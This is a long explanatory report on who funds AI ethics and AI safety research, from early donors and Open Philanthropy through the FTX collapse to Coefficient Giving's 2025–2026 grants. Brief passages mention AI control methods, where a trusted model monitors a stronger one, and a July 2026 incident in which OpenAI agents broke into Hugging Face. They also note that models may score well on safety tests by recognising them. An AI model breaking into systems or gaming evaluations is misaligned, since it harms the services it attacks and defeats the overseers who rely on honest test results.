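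Palfrey did not expect to match the industry's spending. According to Fast Company's *Big Philanthropy teams up to take on Big AI*, the whole $500 million was a quarter of the first funding round of one AI start-up, Thinking Machines Lab. In July 2025, the Gates Foundation, Ballmer Group and other funders had announced $1 billion over 15 years to help create AI tools for people such as public defenders and social workers, AP reported. Humanity AI's money is instead meant to influence how others build and use AI.

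### How much of the $500 million is new

The MacArthur Foundation's *$10 Million to Advance AI By and For People* describes the coalition's money as "new investments". In grant-making, this can include a new grant that renews support a foundation has given for years. A foundation that was already spending $8 million a year on AI and raised this to $10 million when it joined could report $50 million in new grants over five years, but the field would receive only $10 million more than it would have at the old rate.

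If the ten members contributed equally, each would spend $10 million a year. MacArthur has about $9 billion in assets and must distribute roughly $450 million a year under the US payout rule, so its share would be a little over 2 percent of what it already has to distribute. A member of this size could meet its share without much change to its budget, and six of the ten had described themselves as active funders of AI work in 2023.

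The evidence of growth is better for MacArthur than for the other members. Its technology programme spent a little over $5 million a year around 2021, and its first batch of aligned grants came to $10 million. It gave $2 million to AI Now, which had received only $40,000 from MacArthur in 2019. MacArthur was also recruiting a director for a new programme on AI, jobs and the economy. But some of these grants may last several years, so they don't prove that annual spending has doubled, and the batch included $500,000 for Data & Society, which MacArthur has supported since 2014.

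AP reported that members would put "new money" into the pool, so any increase is most likely to be there, though some members might have spent the same sums on AI by themselves. No one can calculate how much of the $500 million is additional until members publish what they spent on AI before and after joining. The additional amount is probably more than zero and well short of the full $500 million.

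### The first pooled grants

On 12 May 2026 the coalition announced "more than $18 million" in pooled grants, of which $8 million went to named recipients and $10 million was for an open call that had not yet started. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists the $8 million as ten grants of $500,000 each and $3 million for AI Civics, a project to give communities a say in how AI is built and used. Data & Society leads the project, and the Digital Public Library of America is its partner for a first phase in public libraries. The 12 grantees in Ford's headline include both organisations.

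Other versions of the announcement can give different totals. The Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) lists only nine of the $500,000 recipients, omitting the Center on Resilience & Digital Justice. The grants it lists total $7.5 million.

Three organisations received both a grant from MacArthur's own batch and money from the pool:

| Recipient | MacArthur's aligned grants | Pooled grants, May 2026 |
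|---|---|---|
| AI Now Institute | $2 million | $500,000 |
| Data & Society | $500,000 | $3 million, for AI Civics |
| Pulitzer Center, which supports reporting on AI | $1 million | $500,000 |
| Five other MacArthur grantees | $6.5 million | none |
| Eight other pooled-fund grantees | none | $4 million |
| Total | $10 million | $8 million |

Projects led by these three groups account for $7.5 million, or about 42 percent of the money in the table. AI Now and Data & Society were already among the best-funded organisations in the field before 2020. The coalition also gave $500,000 each to DAIR, to connect community-based researchers; Student Defense, for guidance on AI in higher education; and Kinfolk Tech, which works on art and collective memory. It gave the same amount to the Partnership on AI, a forum in which companies take part, although the coalition was formed to curb the companies'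 influence.

### The open call

Humanity AI opened the $10 million competition on 10 September 2026 and took applications until 21 October. It had not announced any winners by early December. Grants range from $75,000 to $1 million and can run for up to three years, according to Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* (2026). The money could therefore support between 10 and 133 projects.

The rules favour organising over research, and projects that are mainly research are eligible only if they also advance community leadership and action. Applicants must work in education, labour or culture, which excludes the coalition's other two areas, democracy and security. The people AI affects most must lead the project, and Humanity AI (2026) especially invited groups that had never seen themselves as having a role in AI. A union could apply for money to resist surveillance software at work, for example,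 or teachers could apply to draw up rules for AI in their schools. Technical work such as audits and datasets is eligible if communities shape it, with priority for AI models that anyone can download.

This continues a shift away from research, already under way by 2021, and makes money available to groups that the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative had rarely funded. But a researcher who wants to measure how often a benefits system fails, without running a campaign about it, has to look for money elsewhere.

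### Europe, public money and the companies' foundations

The open call is only for projects in the United States. In Europe, foundations pool money through the European AI & Society Fund, which began in 2020 as the European AI Fund. Its backers have included Open Society, Luminate and Germany's Robert Bosch Stiftung, and it supports civil society groups that try to influence AI policy, including the European Union's AI Act. Humanity AI's members can still fund European work directly. MacArthur, for example, gave the London School of Economics $2 million for a forum on AI and social science.

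US public funding became less reliable in the same period. In April 2025 the National Science Foundation, which had helped pay for Data & Society's early work, began terminating grants on diversity and misinformation. Both subjects overlap with AI ethics, but the terminations covered many fields, and it is hard to tell how much ethics groups lost.

Foundations linked to AI companies were meanwhile offering community groups much larger sums than Humanity AI's open call. In October 2026 the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced $50 million for 163 US nonprofits, an average of about $307,000 each, after an equal first round in 2025. The grants are unrestricted, and recipients may use any company's tools or none. They pay mostly for local services, arts and journalism, so they don't replace funding for research on AI's harms. The same month, the Rockefeller Foundation,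 one of DAIR's first funders, announced a $50 million partnership with the OpenAI Foundation to help cities improve public services with AI. Rockefeller evidently saw no conflict between funding research independent of technology companies and working with a foundation tied to one.

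## The donors who built AI safety, from its first backers to the collapse of FTX

AI safety's first donors were individuals who had made money in technology, and when they started, they had almost nobody to fund. The foundations behind AI ethics, by contrast, had staff, programmes and long-standing causes before they paid for any research on algorithms.

### The first backers

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000 under another name. It first aimed to speed up the creation of AI that could outperform people at any mental task. According to Campos and Schiff, the institute changed its aim in 2005, after its staff realised that such a system might harm humanity or even wipe it out. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, was its lead donor for a time. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who had co-founded the internet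 calling service Skype, became another major donor. Tallinn also co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute in Boston, which both work on threats to humanity's survival.

The sums were small. MIRI raised $1.24 million in 2014. The Future of Humanity Institute, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's research centre at Oxford, had a budget of about £700,000 (roughly $1 million) in 2013. Karnofsky's team at Open Philanthropy collected these figures for a short investigation in 2015 and listed only three other organisations, each too new to have published a budget.

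Elon Musk increased the scale of funding in January 2015 with a $10 million donation to the Future of Life Institute for regranting to researchers. About 300 teams applied for a total of nearly $100 million. That July the institute awarded about $7 million to 37 projects, including roughly $1.2 million from Open Philanthropy. The call for proposals covered much more than extinction. It included research on how to prove that a program meets its specification and how to keep control of a running system, as well as on legal liability for autonomous machines, privacy under surveillance, and jobs. Many of those topics would now count as AI ethics.

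Karnofsky's team took the number of applications as one sign that there was useful research to fund. This is weak evidence, because researchers follow funding. A computer scientist who already works on software verification, for example, has an incentive to call it safety research when a new fund offers to pay for it.

### The case for early money

In 2012, while running GiveWell, Karnofsky argued publicly against donating to MIRI. Four years later, in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), he announced that risks from advanced AI would be a major priority for Open Philanthropy that year.

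Karnofsky's argument depended on expected value, which multiplies how much an outcome matters by how likely it is. He was only moderately confident in his estimate of a 10 percent chance of transformative AI within 20 years, but highly confident that the chance was at least 1 percent. He thought the stakes were so much higher than in Open Philanthropy's work on US policy that they more than made up for a 90 percent chance that work on AI would be irrelevant in that period. He could think of no other technology as likely to change the world as much, as soon, with such a gap between the best and worst outcomes.

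He argued that twenty years is an urgent timescale for a philanthropist, because donors have often had their greatest effect by helping a field to grow, which takes decades. Students have to choose the subject, find supervisors and eventually train students of their own. If nobody pays for this until the danger is obvious, there may be too few experts when they are needed. Early grants could also make a large difference because the field was so small. Open Philanthropy's first grant to a Berkeley research centre, worth about $1.1 million a year, equalled about half the combined budgets of MIRI and the Oxford institute.

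The main argument against early funding was that later researchers would do the work better. By the time advanced AI was close, its designers might be using quite different methods, and many capable people would be working on a problem that had become clearer. Karnofsky's team acknowledged this risk in 2015, but replied that some AI researchers thought very powerful systems could arrive within ten years, and that a mature research effort would take years to build. They also expected some of the work to help with nearer problems, such as surveillance and autonomous weapons. These arguments make early funding a reasonable bet for someone who accepts the 10 percent estimate, though they don't show that a dollar did more good in 2016 than it would in 2026.

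Karnofsky worried that he was in an "echo chamber", with his closest technical advisers and the effective altruism community reinforcing his views. To test those views, he and his colleagues asked 35 AI researchers and students to talk, and 25 agreed. They met fewer strong sceptics than they had expected. But a few prominent researchers who might have been highly sceptical declined, and most of those who agreed had not thought much about the subject. The conversations suggest the field was not hostile, but they don't confirm his estimates.

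He also thought the money could do harm. Publicity about extreme risks might lead to exaggerated news stories and then to premature regulation, which in 2016 he expected to be unhelpful or worse. The foundations that funded AI ethics were meanwhile paying lawyers and campaigners to get rules changed. Open Philanthropy wanted technical research, advice to policymakers and more trained people. Few projects were ready to fund, so at first it expected to commit a larger share of its senior staff's time than of its money.

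### Open Philanthropy's programme and the Berkeley centre

By 2023 Open Philanthropy had recommended about $336 million in grants for AI safety, some 12 percent of all its giving. The average grant was $1.67 million but the median was only about $257,000, because a few very large grants pulled up the average. Three recipients account for about $149 million:

| Recipient | Grants | Total |
|---|---|---|
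| Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Georgetown University | $55 million (2019), $8 million and $38.9 million (2021) | $101.9 million |
| OpenAI | $30 million (2017) | $30 million |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI, University of California, Berkeley | $5.6 million (2016), $12 million (2021) | $17.5 million |

If the $336 million includes all these grants, the three received about 44 percent of it.

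The Berkeley centre is the closest of the three to the field-building that Karnofsky had described. Its head, Stuart Russell, co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. Open Philanthropy wrote in *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* that it hoped an academic centre would help establish safety as a research field and make it easier for others to enter. MIRI could not easily do this, because few of its staff had a background in mainstream AI research.

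The centre works on "value alignment", which Conn (2016), in *New Center for Human-Compatible AI*, describes as training systems to find out what a person really wants instead of relying only on their initial programming. For example, a household robot might watch its owner cook and infer that she wants a quick dinner and an intact kitchen, although she asked only for dinner. One method is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers someone's goals from their behaviour.

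Open Philanthropy's first grant, $5,555,550 over five years, was the centre's main source of money. Open Philanthropy renewed it in January 2021 for another five years. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* now gives the renewal amount as $11,955,246, a little more than twice the original annual rate. The two grants gave Russell's group ten years of fairly secure income, which is unusual for academic research.

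### The OpenAI grant

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended $30 million for OpenAI over three years. OpenAI was then a 15-month-old nonprofit, and most of its work was on making AI more capable. It had originally asked about money for safety research, but Open Philanthropy instead proposed general support and a board seat for Karnofsky. Open Philanthropy (2017) wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership", not mainly on what the money would buy.

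Open Philanthropy reasoned that if transformative AI came soon, an organisation at the forefront of research would influence the outcome far more than one that only studied the risks. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted the first description best. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and argue for alignment research and analysis of future policy problems. Open Philanthropy also hoped that a leading laboratory's interest would make safety research more respectable and create better jobs for people who wanted to do it.

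Karnofsky shared a house with Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, two OpenAI researchers who also advised Open Philanthropy, and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties when it announced the grant. The announcement did not mention that Sam Altman, one of OpenAI's founders, had led a $50 million investment in Moskovitz's software company, Asana, the year before. Politico reported that link in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023).

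Critics objected to the grant within weeks. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that Open Philanthropy's seat came at a high price, even though $30 million was only 3 percent of the $1 billion in pledges that OpenAI's founders had announced. If OpenAI gave up a seat for so small a share of its money, Hoffman reasoned, it must have wanted something else, most likely an endorsement. Hoffman counted the grant as larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined, so a donor or job-seeker who knew little about the field would conclude that OpenAI was a safety organisation. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* records a grant of $3.75 million over three years, an eighth as much.

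Readers of Hoffman's post replied that OpenAI had famous founders, had no trouble hiring and hardly needed a charity's endorsement. One added that money pledged to OpenAI might not all be in hand, so $30 million might matter more than it seemed. Hoffman answered that the grant was mainly an endorsement if the money was trivial to OpenAI, but that if it was substantial, Open Philanthropy had paid to expand an organisation he believed was making AI more dangerous.

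Later figures suggest that Open Philanthropy's grant was a substantial part of OpenAI's funding. OpenAI eventually reported receiving about $130 million in donations to the nonprofit, so the full grant would be about 23 percent of the total. In 2017 OpenAI spent $7.9 million, a quarter of its expenses, on cloud computing. That implies total expenses of about $32 million, of which Open Philanthropy's $10 million a year would have covered nearly a third.

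Moskovitz later answered the charge that the grant had helped to create OpenAI or speed it up. He put the chance that OpenAI would not have started without the grant at "effectively 0%", and he was plainly right, since OpenAI had already been running for more than a year when the grant was made. He thought that without the grant OpenAI would most likely have run short of money sooner, and so moved earlier to the for-profit company and fundraising that followed in 2019. Alternatively, its other backers might have given more. He hoped that taking part had slowed OpenAI down, and doubted that it had added any speed.

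The reply is more convincing about whether OpenAI would have existed without the grant than about whether the grant sped it up. Progress in AI research depends partly on how many expensive experiments a laboratory can afford. Suppose each costs $1 million and has a 1 percent chance of producing a breakthrough that attracts big investors. With 100 experiments, the chance of at least one breakthrough is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. Another $30 million would pay for 30 more experiments and raise the chance to about 73 percent. The grant adds nothing if another donor or investor would have supplied the same $30 million. Microsoft did invest $1 billion in July 2019, but by then OpenAI had impressive language models to show. Musk, one of the original backers, left the board in early 2018 and stopped giving, which makes it less certain that the other founders would have filled the gap. OpenAI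 would probably have found the money, perhaps later or on worse terms, so the grant may have sped it up a little.

If the money changed little, the grant has to be judged by what Karnofsky did with his seat on OpenAI's board. Moskovitz wrote that Karnofsky was "holding space for safety and governance concerns", but that influence on a board is hard to establish and that he was unsure what he could legally share. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, after Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, had helped to found Anthropic, a rival AI company. Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy analyst, joined the same year. In November 2023 Toner and three other directors dismissed Altman as chief executive. Altman was back within five days, and Toner left the board. Defenders of the grant can point out that a board with safety-minded members came close to replacing OpenAI's leader. Opponents can answer that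 the directors failed to keep him out. The episode is only indirect evidence about the 2017 grant, since Karnofsky had left two years earlier.

A spokesperson told Politico that the grant was "to support work on AI safety, not an equity investment". Open Philanthropy received no shares, but its grant was for general support, so the money was not restricted to safety work.

### The Georgetown think tank

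In January 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended $55 million over five years to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University in Washington. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, had run the US intelligence agencies' research organisation. CSET was to give the government nonpartisan advice on technology and security, starting with AI.

Open Philanthropy argued in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* that national security officials often confused being ahead in technology with being safe. A country that leads in military AI can still suffer an accident, or help create a danger that no single machine causes. For example, if two rivals both adopt systems that can strike within minutes, each has less time to check a false alarm and more reason to fire first. Open Philanthropy expected governments to face more decisions about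 AI and wanted people who understood such dangers to advise them.

Open Philanthropy again worried that drawing officials' attention to AI could bring premature regulation. It also wrote that it would need to reconsider its support if Matheny left. It recommended another $8 million in January 2021. Matheny left for the White House later that year, but in August, with Dewey Murdick in charge, Open Philanthropy approved a third and much larger sum.

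Sources disagree on the size of the August grant. *CSET Receives $42 Million Grant, Set to Self-Fund Through 2025*, in Georgetown's student newspaper, The Hoya, gives $42 million, the figure that most later accounts repeat. Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)* records $38.92 million over three years. Neither explains the difference. By the funder's figures, the three grants total $101.9 million, which is consistent with The Hoya's report that CSET had received more than $100 million.

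CSET had published more than 120 reports by then, on subjects including military AI and robotics patents. Much of this is security research that few people would call AI safety if another funder had paid for it. Yet CSET may account for 30 percent of Open Philanthropy's AI safety spending up to 2023. Technical research on controlling AI therefore received considerably less than the total.

Politico described CSET as almost entirely funded by Open Philanthropy, though the Hewlett Foundation and a university network for public interest technology also gave to it. CSET's spokesperson told Politico that the center kept "complete and independent discretion" over its research and recommendations.

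### Cryptocurrency gifts in 2021

A boom in cryptocurrency prices brought a few safety groups more money than they had ever had. In 2021 MIRI received $15.6 million from an anonymous donor and about $4 million from Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of the Ethereum network. Together these gifts were about 16 times what MIRI raised in all of 2014.

Buterin's gift to the Future of Life Institute was far larger. The developers of Shiba Inu, a cryptocurrency that began as a joke, had sent him an enormous quantity of their tokens as publicity, and he gave many of them away. The institute's share had a recorded value of about $665 million, almost twice the total Open Philanthropy had recommended for AI safety by 2023.

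The two figures are hard to compare, though. A gift of tokens is recorded at their price when the charity receives them. If the charity owns a large share of all the tokens, selling them will push down the price, so it may end up with much less cash. The gift also went to one organisation, which could keep the proceeds for future years. The first grant programme it announced from Buterin's money was for $25 million, and it also set up fellowships for doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers. A total for 2021 that includes the $665 million therefore counts money that the institute had mostly not yet spent on research.

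### How the Survival and Flourishing Fund allocates money

Tallinn became the main donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which began making grants in 2019 and had given roughly $50 million to AI safety by about 2023. Moskovitz and Tuna hired staff to choose their grants, whereas the fund uses what it calls the S-process, in which several "recommenders" judge the applications and a computer simulation combines their views. Tallinn, Moskovitz and FTX also invested in Anthropic.

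Each recommender studies the applications and draws a curve for each one, showing how valuable another dollar would be at every level of funding. The curve normally slopes downwards, since an organisation's first $100,000 may keep it open while the tenth $100,000 pays for something less important. The recommenders discuss their judgements and revise their curves. The donor draws similar curves for the recommenders, to show how much money to entrust to each. The program then allocates the simulated budget in small steps, each time putting a recommender's money where that person thinks the next dollar would do the most good, given what everyone has allocated so far. The donor looks at the results and makes the final decisions.

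In a simplified example, a donor has $400,000 and trusts two recommenders, Ana and Ben, equally. They take turns allocating $100,000 at a time. The table shows the value each assigns to an applicant's first and second $100,000.

| Applicant | Ana: first, second | Ben: first, second |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 10, 6 | 8, 4 |
| Training course | 7, 3 | 2, 1 |
| Think tank | 0, 0 | 9, 5 |

1. Ana's first $100,000 goes to the laboratory, which she values at 10.
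2. The laboratory now has its first $100,000, so Ben values another grant to it at only 4. His money goes to the think tank, at 9.
3. Ana values the laboratory's second $100,000 at 6 and the course's first at 7, so the course gets the money.
4. Ben values the think tank's second $100,000 at 5 and the laboratory's at 4, so the think tank gets the money.

The think tank ends up with $200,000, and the laboratory and the course with $100,000 each. Ana considers the think tank worthless, but it receives the most because Ben is enthusiastic. If the donor had averaged their scores, the laboratory would have received $200,000 and the think tank $100,000. The fund prefers its own method because a committee that needs agreement tends to choose safe applicants that nobody dislikes, and may miss an unusual project that only one expert understands. But one person's mistake can also get a bad project funded.

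The method also gives recommenders a reason to exaggerate. Suppose Ana pretends that the laboratory is worthless. She then puts both her grants into the course, and Ben, after funding the think tank once, gives his second $100,000 to the laboratory because it still has no funding. By Ana's true values, the result is worth 10 + 7 + 3 = 20, compared with 10 + 7 = 17 when she was honest, because Ben has paid for something they both wanted. The arithmetic alone doesn't prevent this, but open discussion makes it harder, and a donor who notices it can give Ana less money to allocate next time.

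The Survival and Flourishing Fund's median AI safety grant was about $100,000, which suits small organisations. Individuals more often applied to the Long-Term Future Fund, a pooled fund within effective altruism that might, for example, pay someone to study for a few months before applying for a research job. Its median AI safety grant was about $25,000. In 2022, about 40 percent of its money came from Open Philanthropy, and it had also received donations through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The three funders were therefore less independent of one another than they seemed to someone applying to all of them.

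### The FTX Future Fund

For most of 2022 it looked as though the field would gain a donor as large as Moskovitz and Tuna. Sam Bankman-Fried said he had gone into finance to give away what he earned, and his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, had made him a multibillionaire. On 28 February 2022 FTX's charitable foundation launched the Future Fund to support work on humanity's long-term prospects. The fund planned to give away at least $100 million that year and perhaps as much as $1 billion. Nick Beckstead, who had investigated MIRI's 2017 grant for Open Philanthropy, ran it.

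The fund moved quickly, holding an open call for applications and giving more than 100 people their own budgets for regranting, to reach projects its small staff would not have heard of. By the end of June it reported 262 grants and investments worth $132 million. About $20 million of this, or 15 percent, was for AI safety, and the rest went to causes such as preventing pandemics and building effective altruism. By September the total was more than $160 million. The AI safety portion had reached about $32 million by August, around a fifth.

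The fund's AI grants varied widely in size. Ought, a nonprofit, was to receive $5 million to build Elicit, a research assistant based on language models. The fund awarded $1.5 million to Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell, for alignment theory, $490,000 to a summer programme for students of machine learning safety, and $250,000 for a survey of experts on when AI will outperform people. In September it also offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for essays that changed its staff's minds about the risks and timing of advanced AI.

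These amounts are mostly commitments. The fund's public database listed grants, not payments, so it is unclear how much of the $32 million reached AI safety groups. Multi-year grants and those approved in the autumn were the most likely not to have been paid in full.

### The collapse and the claims for repayment

In early November 2022 customers rushed to withdraw their money from FTX and found that it could not pay them. Bankman-Fried had used billions of dollars of their deposits, partly to support his trading firm, Alameda Research. The Future Fund's whole team resigned on 10 November and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

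Grantees still waiting for money became, at best, creditors of a bankrupt business, and those who had already received it risked having to return it. Under US bankruptcy law, the managers of a failed company's estate can recover some payments the company made before it failed. If the company was insolvent and got nothing of similar value in return, they can usually go back two years, and state laws may allow longer. A donor gets nothing of similar value for a gift, so a charity can owe the money back even if it knew nothing of any fraud. The Future Fund had existed for less than nine months, so all its grants fell within the two-year period.

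Suppose a researcher left a job in July 2022 for an $80,000 grant from FTX, and by November had received half of it and spent $20,000. The other $40,000 would never arrive. Spending the $20,000 left would also be risky, because the FTX estate might claim the full $40,000 already paid. The researcher would have to find a new funder quickly or look for another job.

Some recipients returned money without a court order. The Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano had founded after leaving OpenAI, decided to return a $1.25 million grant because it believed the money morally belonged to FTX's customers and creditors. Effective Ventures, the umbrella charity that then housed 80,000 Hours and several other effective altruist projects, agreed to pay the estate about $26.8 million. This equaled everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022, only part of which had been for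 AI.

The estate also pursued others, including the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit that had received $6.5 million between May and September 2022. In October 2023, the estate asked a court for permission to demand records from the center. Charities facing unresolved claims had to spend money on lawyers and hold money in reserve that would otherwise have gone to research. The estate eventually recovered enough, partly by selling FTX's stake in Anthropic, to repay most customers the dollar value of their accounts at the time of the bankruptcy.

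Other funders replaced some of the lost money. Open Philanthropy invited FTX's former grantees to apply for support, but it paused most new commitments in this area while it worked out how selective it needed to be now that there were fewer donors. In 2023 it ran its own essay competition on AI risk, with $225,000 in prizes. The collapse also hurt effective altruism's reputation, which made it harder for some of its organisations to raise money. Moskovitz still expected to give more to reduce the risk of extinction. He thought he and Tuna were spending too little on it, partly because the Future Fund had gone and partly because he now expected advanced AI to arrive sooner. He also hoped other large donors would come forward.

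## AI safety funding since 2023

AI safety lost far less money when FTX collapsed than it later gained from other donors. FTX's Future Fund had promised the field about $32 million by August 2022. In 2025, Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving that November, made about $400 million in publicly listed grants for AI safety. That was more than it had recommended in all the years up to 2023.

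Most of the increase came from making more grants rather than larger ones. Coefficient listed 226 AI safety grants for 2025, averaging about $1.8 million. The average up to 2023 was $1.67 million, which implies only about 200 grants over that entire period.

The recovery was slow at first. In 2023 many people in the field thought money was very tight, while Open Philanthropy's staff said they wanted to spend more. Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants there, later wrote that a shortage of grantmakers had held the programme back, partly because people with the right technical background were hard to hire. The team had also looked for good projects it was missing, and found surprisingly few that were ready to start. The two problems are connected, since part of a grantmaker's job is to create projects. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026), a former member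 of Coefficient's staff describes recruiting founders as well as judging applications.

In autumn 2023, Open Philanthropy advertised more than 20 jobs across its catastrophic risk teams. In 2025, it invited applications for technical research. Coefficient Giving wrote in its *Request for Proposals* that many AI researchers and developers now expected human-level AI within a decade.

By 2025, some research groups could raise money from several funders at once. FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit, secured more than $30 million in commitments that year, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Its main supporters included Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and CSET, the Georgetown think tank. Coefficient had provided most of CSET's funding, so these funders were probably less independent of one another than they appear.

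### From Open Philanthropy to Coefficient Giving

Open Philanthropy had worked mainly for Moskovitz and Tuna's Good Ventures. Its new name, Coefficient, marked a shift towards serving other donors as well. Coefficient runs 13 funds, each for one cause and open to other donors, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site. A donor who cares about AI but not about farm animals can therefore give to the AI fund alone. The "co" stands for collaboration, and "efficient" for the organisation's interest in cost-effectiveness.

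Tuna told Stanford PACS that chief executive Alexander Berger chose the name to mark "a new chapter as an explicitly multidonor organization". She recalled how hard it had been to start giving 15 years earlier, and wanted to offer new donors the help she had received from other donors and foundation leaders.

Moskovitz and Tuna still provided most of the roughly $1 billion that Coefficient directed in 2025. Other donors gave about $200 million, roughly a fifth of the total.

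The couple have also chosen to give faster. GiveWell reported that Good Ventures' assets had grown and that the foundation wanted to spend them sooner. *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026) gives Coefficient's two reasons. The first is that if other donors are about to arrive, they will fund the best remaining projects later, so an early donor does more good by filling this year's gaps than by joining a crowded field in a few years. The second is that grantees need time to hire and plan before they can use much larger sums. Reid was writing about global health, but both arguments also apply to AI safety, where many donors also think the work may only be able to help for a few more years.

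### What the main funders give

The table gives approximate figures for AI safety alone, as of August 2026. They come mostly from public grant lists and the funders' own statements, and nearly all the 2026 figures are forecasts.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 (expected) | Where the 2026 figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | Estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | First half of the year, doubled |
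| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million | Estimated part of a $1 billion plan for all causes |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million | Its stated plan, which may include other causes |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | Middle of its planned range of $20–40 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Estimate |
| Lightcone Commons | none | $20 million | Estimate |
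| Total | $535 million | $1.77 billion | |

By these figures, the field's funding would more than triple in a year. The total double-counts some money, because a few of these funders give through one another, and it leaves out several funds that gave $10 million or less.

The figure for Coefficient matters most and may be too high. Coefficient was on track to give away $2 billion across all causes in 2026, according to an interview for the news site Semafor (Smith 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). It had set aside $1 billion of that in July for GiveWell's recommendations in global health. If it paid out all of that $1 billion and also spent $1 billion on AI safety, it would have nothing left for farm animal welfare, pandemics or scientific research.

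The two sums are consistent if some of the global health money goes out later. By the end of November, Coefficient had funded $373.4 million of the grants that GiveWell recommended in 2026, well short of $1 billion. Berger told Smith in August that Coefficient had so far spent more than twice as much as the year before. If its AI safety funding had grown at the same rate as the rest of its spending, that funding would be about $800 million in 2026, and the total in the table would be nearly $1.6 billion.

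Longview Philanthropy, which the barrister Natalie Cargill founded in 2018, mainly advises wealthy donors on where to give. The total on its website rose by $177 million in six months, from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June 2026. Doubling that increase gives roughly the $350 million in the table. This treats the two halves of the year as equal, but one or two very large gifts could easily make them differ. Longview's $60 million in 2025 was more than twice its 2024 figure.

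Macroscopic Ventures is a Swiss nonprofit that also invests for profit. Its interests include the misuse of AI, the welfare of AI systems and cooperation between them. In autumn 2026 it worked with Astralis Foundation on *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for proposals worth about $10 million. The call asked how countries other than the United States and China could help make AI safe, for instance by serving as neutral monitors of agreements between others. Most grants were to be between $100,000 and $2 million. Schmidt Sciences, which Eric and Wendy Schmidt finance, pays mostly for academic research, and its larger AI programme also supports work on making AI more capable.

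The Survival and Flourishing Fund is the only funder in the table with a lower figure for 2026. Its main donor, Jaan Tallinn, may not have been giving less, because he also helped finance a new platform, Lightcone Commons, as did Moskovitz and the Long-Term Future Fund. The platform uses the same S-process but aims to run four rounds a year with shorter applications. Funders who like the same project can split its cost, and nobody has to commit money in advance. The platform had decided its first round of grants by late November.

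### The grants to Redwood Research and Resolution

Coefficient gave $36 million to Redwood Research in November 2025, Smith reported. Redwood is a nonprofit known for its work on "AI control", meaning ways to stop a model from doing serious damage even if it is trying to. One method is to have a weaker but more trusted model check a stronger model's work and pass anything suspicious to a person.

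In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in Redwood and one other organisation to analyse the breach. Berger told Smith that this kind of expertise "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". He has an obvious interest in thinking so, but Coefficient did help Redwood get started, and he pointed out that government safety institutes have had trouble keeping their staff.

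Coefficient's grant to Resolution was more than four times as large. Resolution, a nonprofit originally called Sequent, began work in June 2026 and announced the $160 million grant the following month. The grant includes $108 million that is unconditional and $52 million that depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs. Pirate Wires (2026) reported that Berger called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet". The unconditional part alone is more than Open Philanthropy's three grants to CSET combined.

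Resolution wants to use AI models to speed up alignment research, especially theory. It argues that models can now make real progress on theoretical problems, and that theory offers better ways to check their work than research that tries to raise a score. A mathematician or a computer program can check each step of a proof. A better score on a safety test is harder to interpret, because a model may do well by recognising the test. Resolution also plans experiments, though no large training runs. It says it will count evidence of why alignment is hard as a useful result.

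Much of the money will go on salaries and computing. Resolution offers salaries well above the norm for nonprofits and universities, though it can't match the shares that AI companies give their staff. The unconditional part of the money also includes a small budget for regranting.

Coefficient confirmed the grant six weeks after its first conversation with Resolution. That speed makes sense for a funder who thinks, as Resolution does, that superintelligence could arrive within a few years. Resolution was too new to have results to examine, so Coefficient had to rely on its judgement of the founders. Coefficient is holding back about a third of the money, which limits its loss if Resolution can't find the researchers it wants. Resolution has no other funder for now, but hopes to raise more from others once it has shown that its method works.

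### Wealth from OpenAI and Anthropic

AI companies have become a source of charitable money. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation owns 26 percent of OpenAI and appoints its board. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) values the stake at about $130 billion, which implies that the whole company is worth $500 billion.

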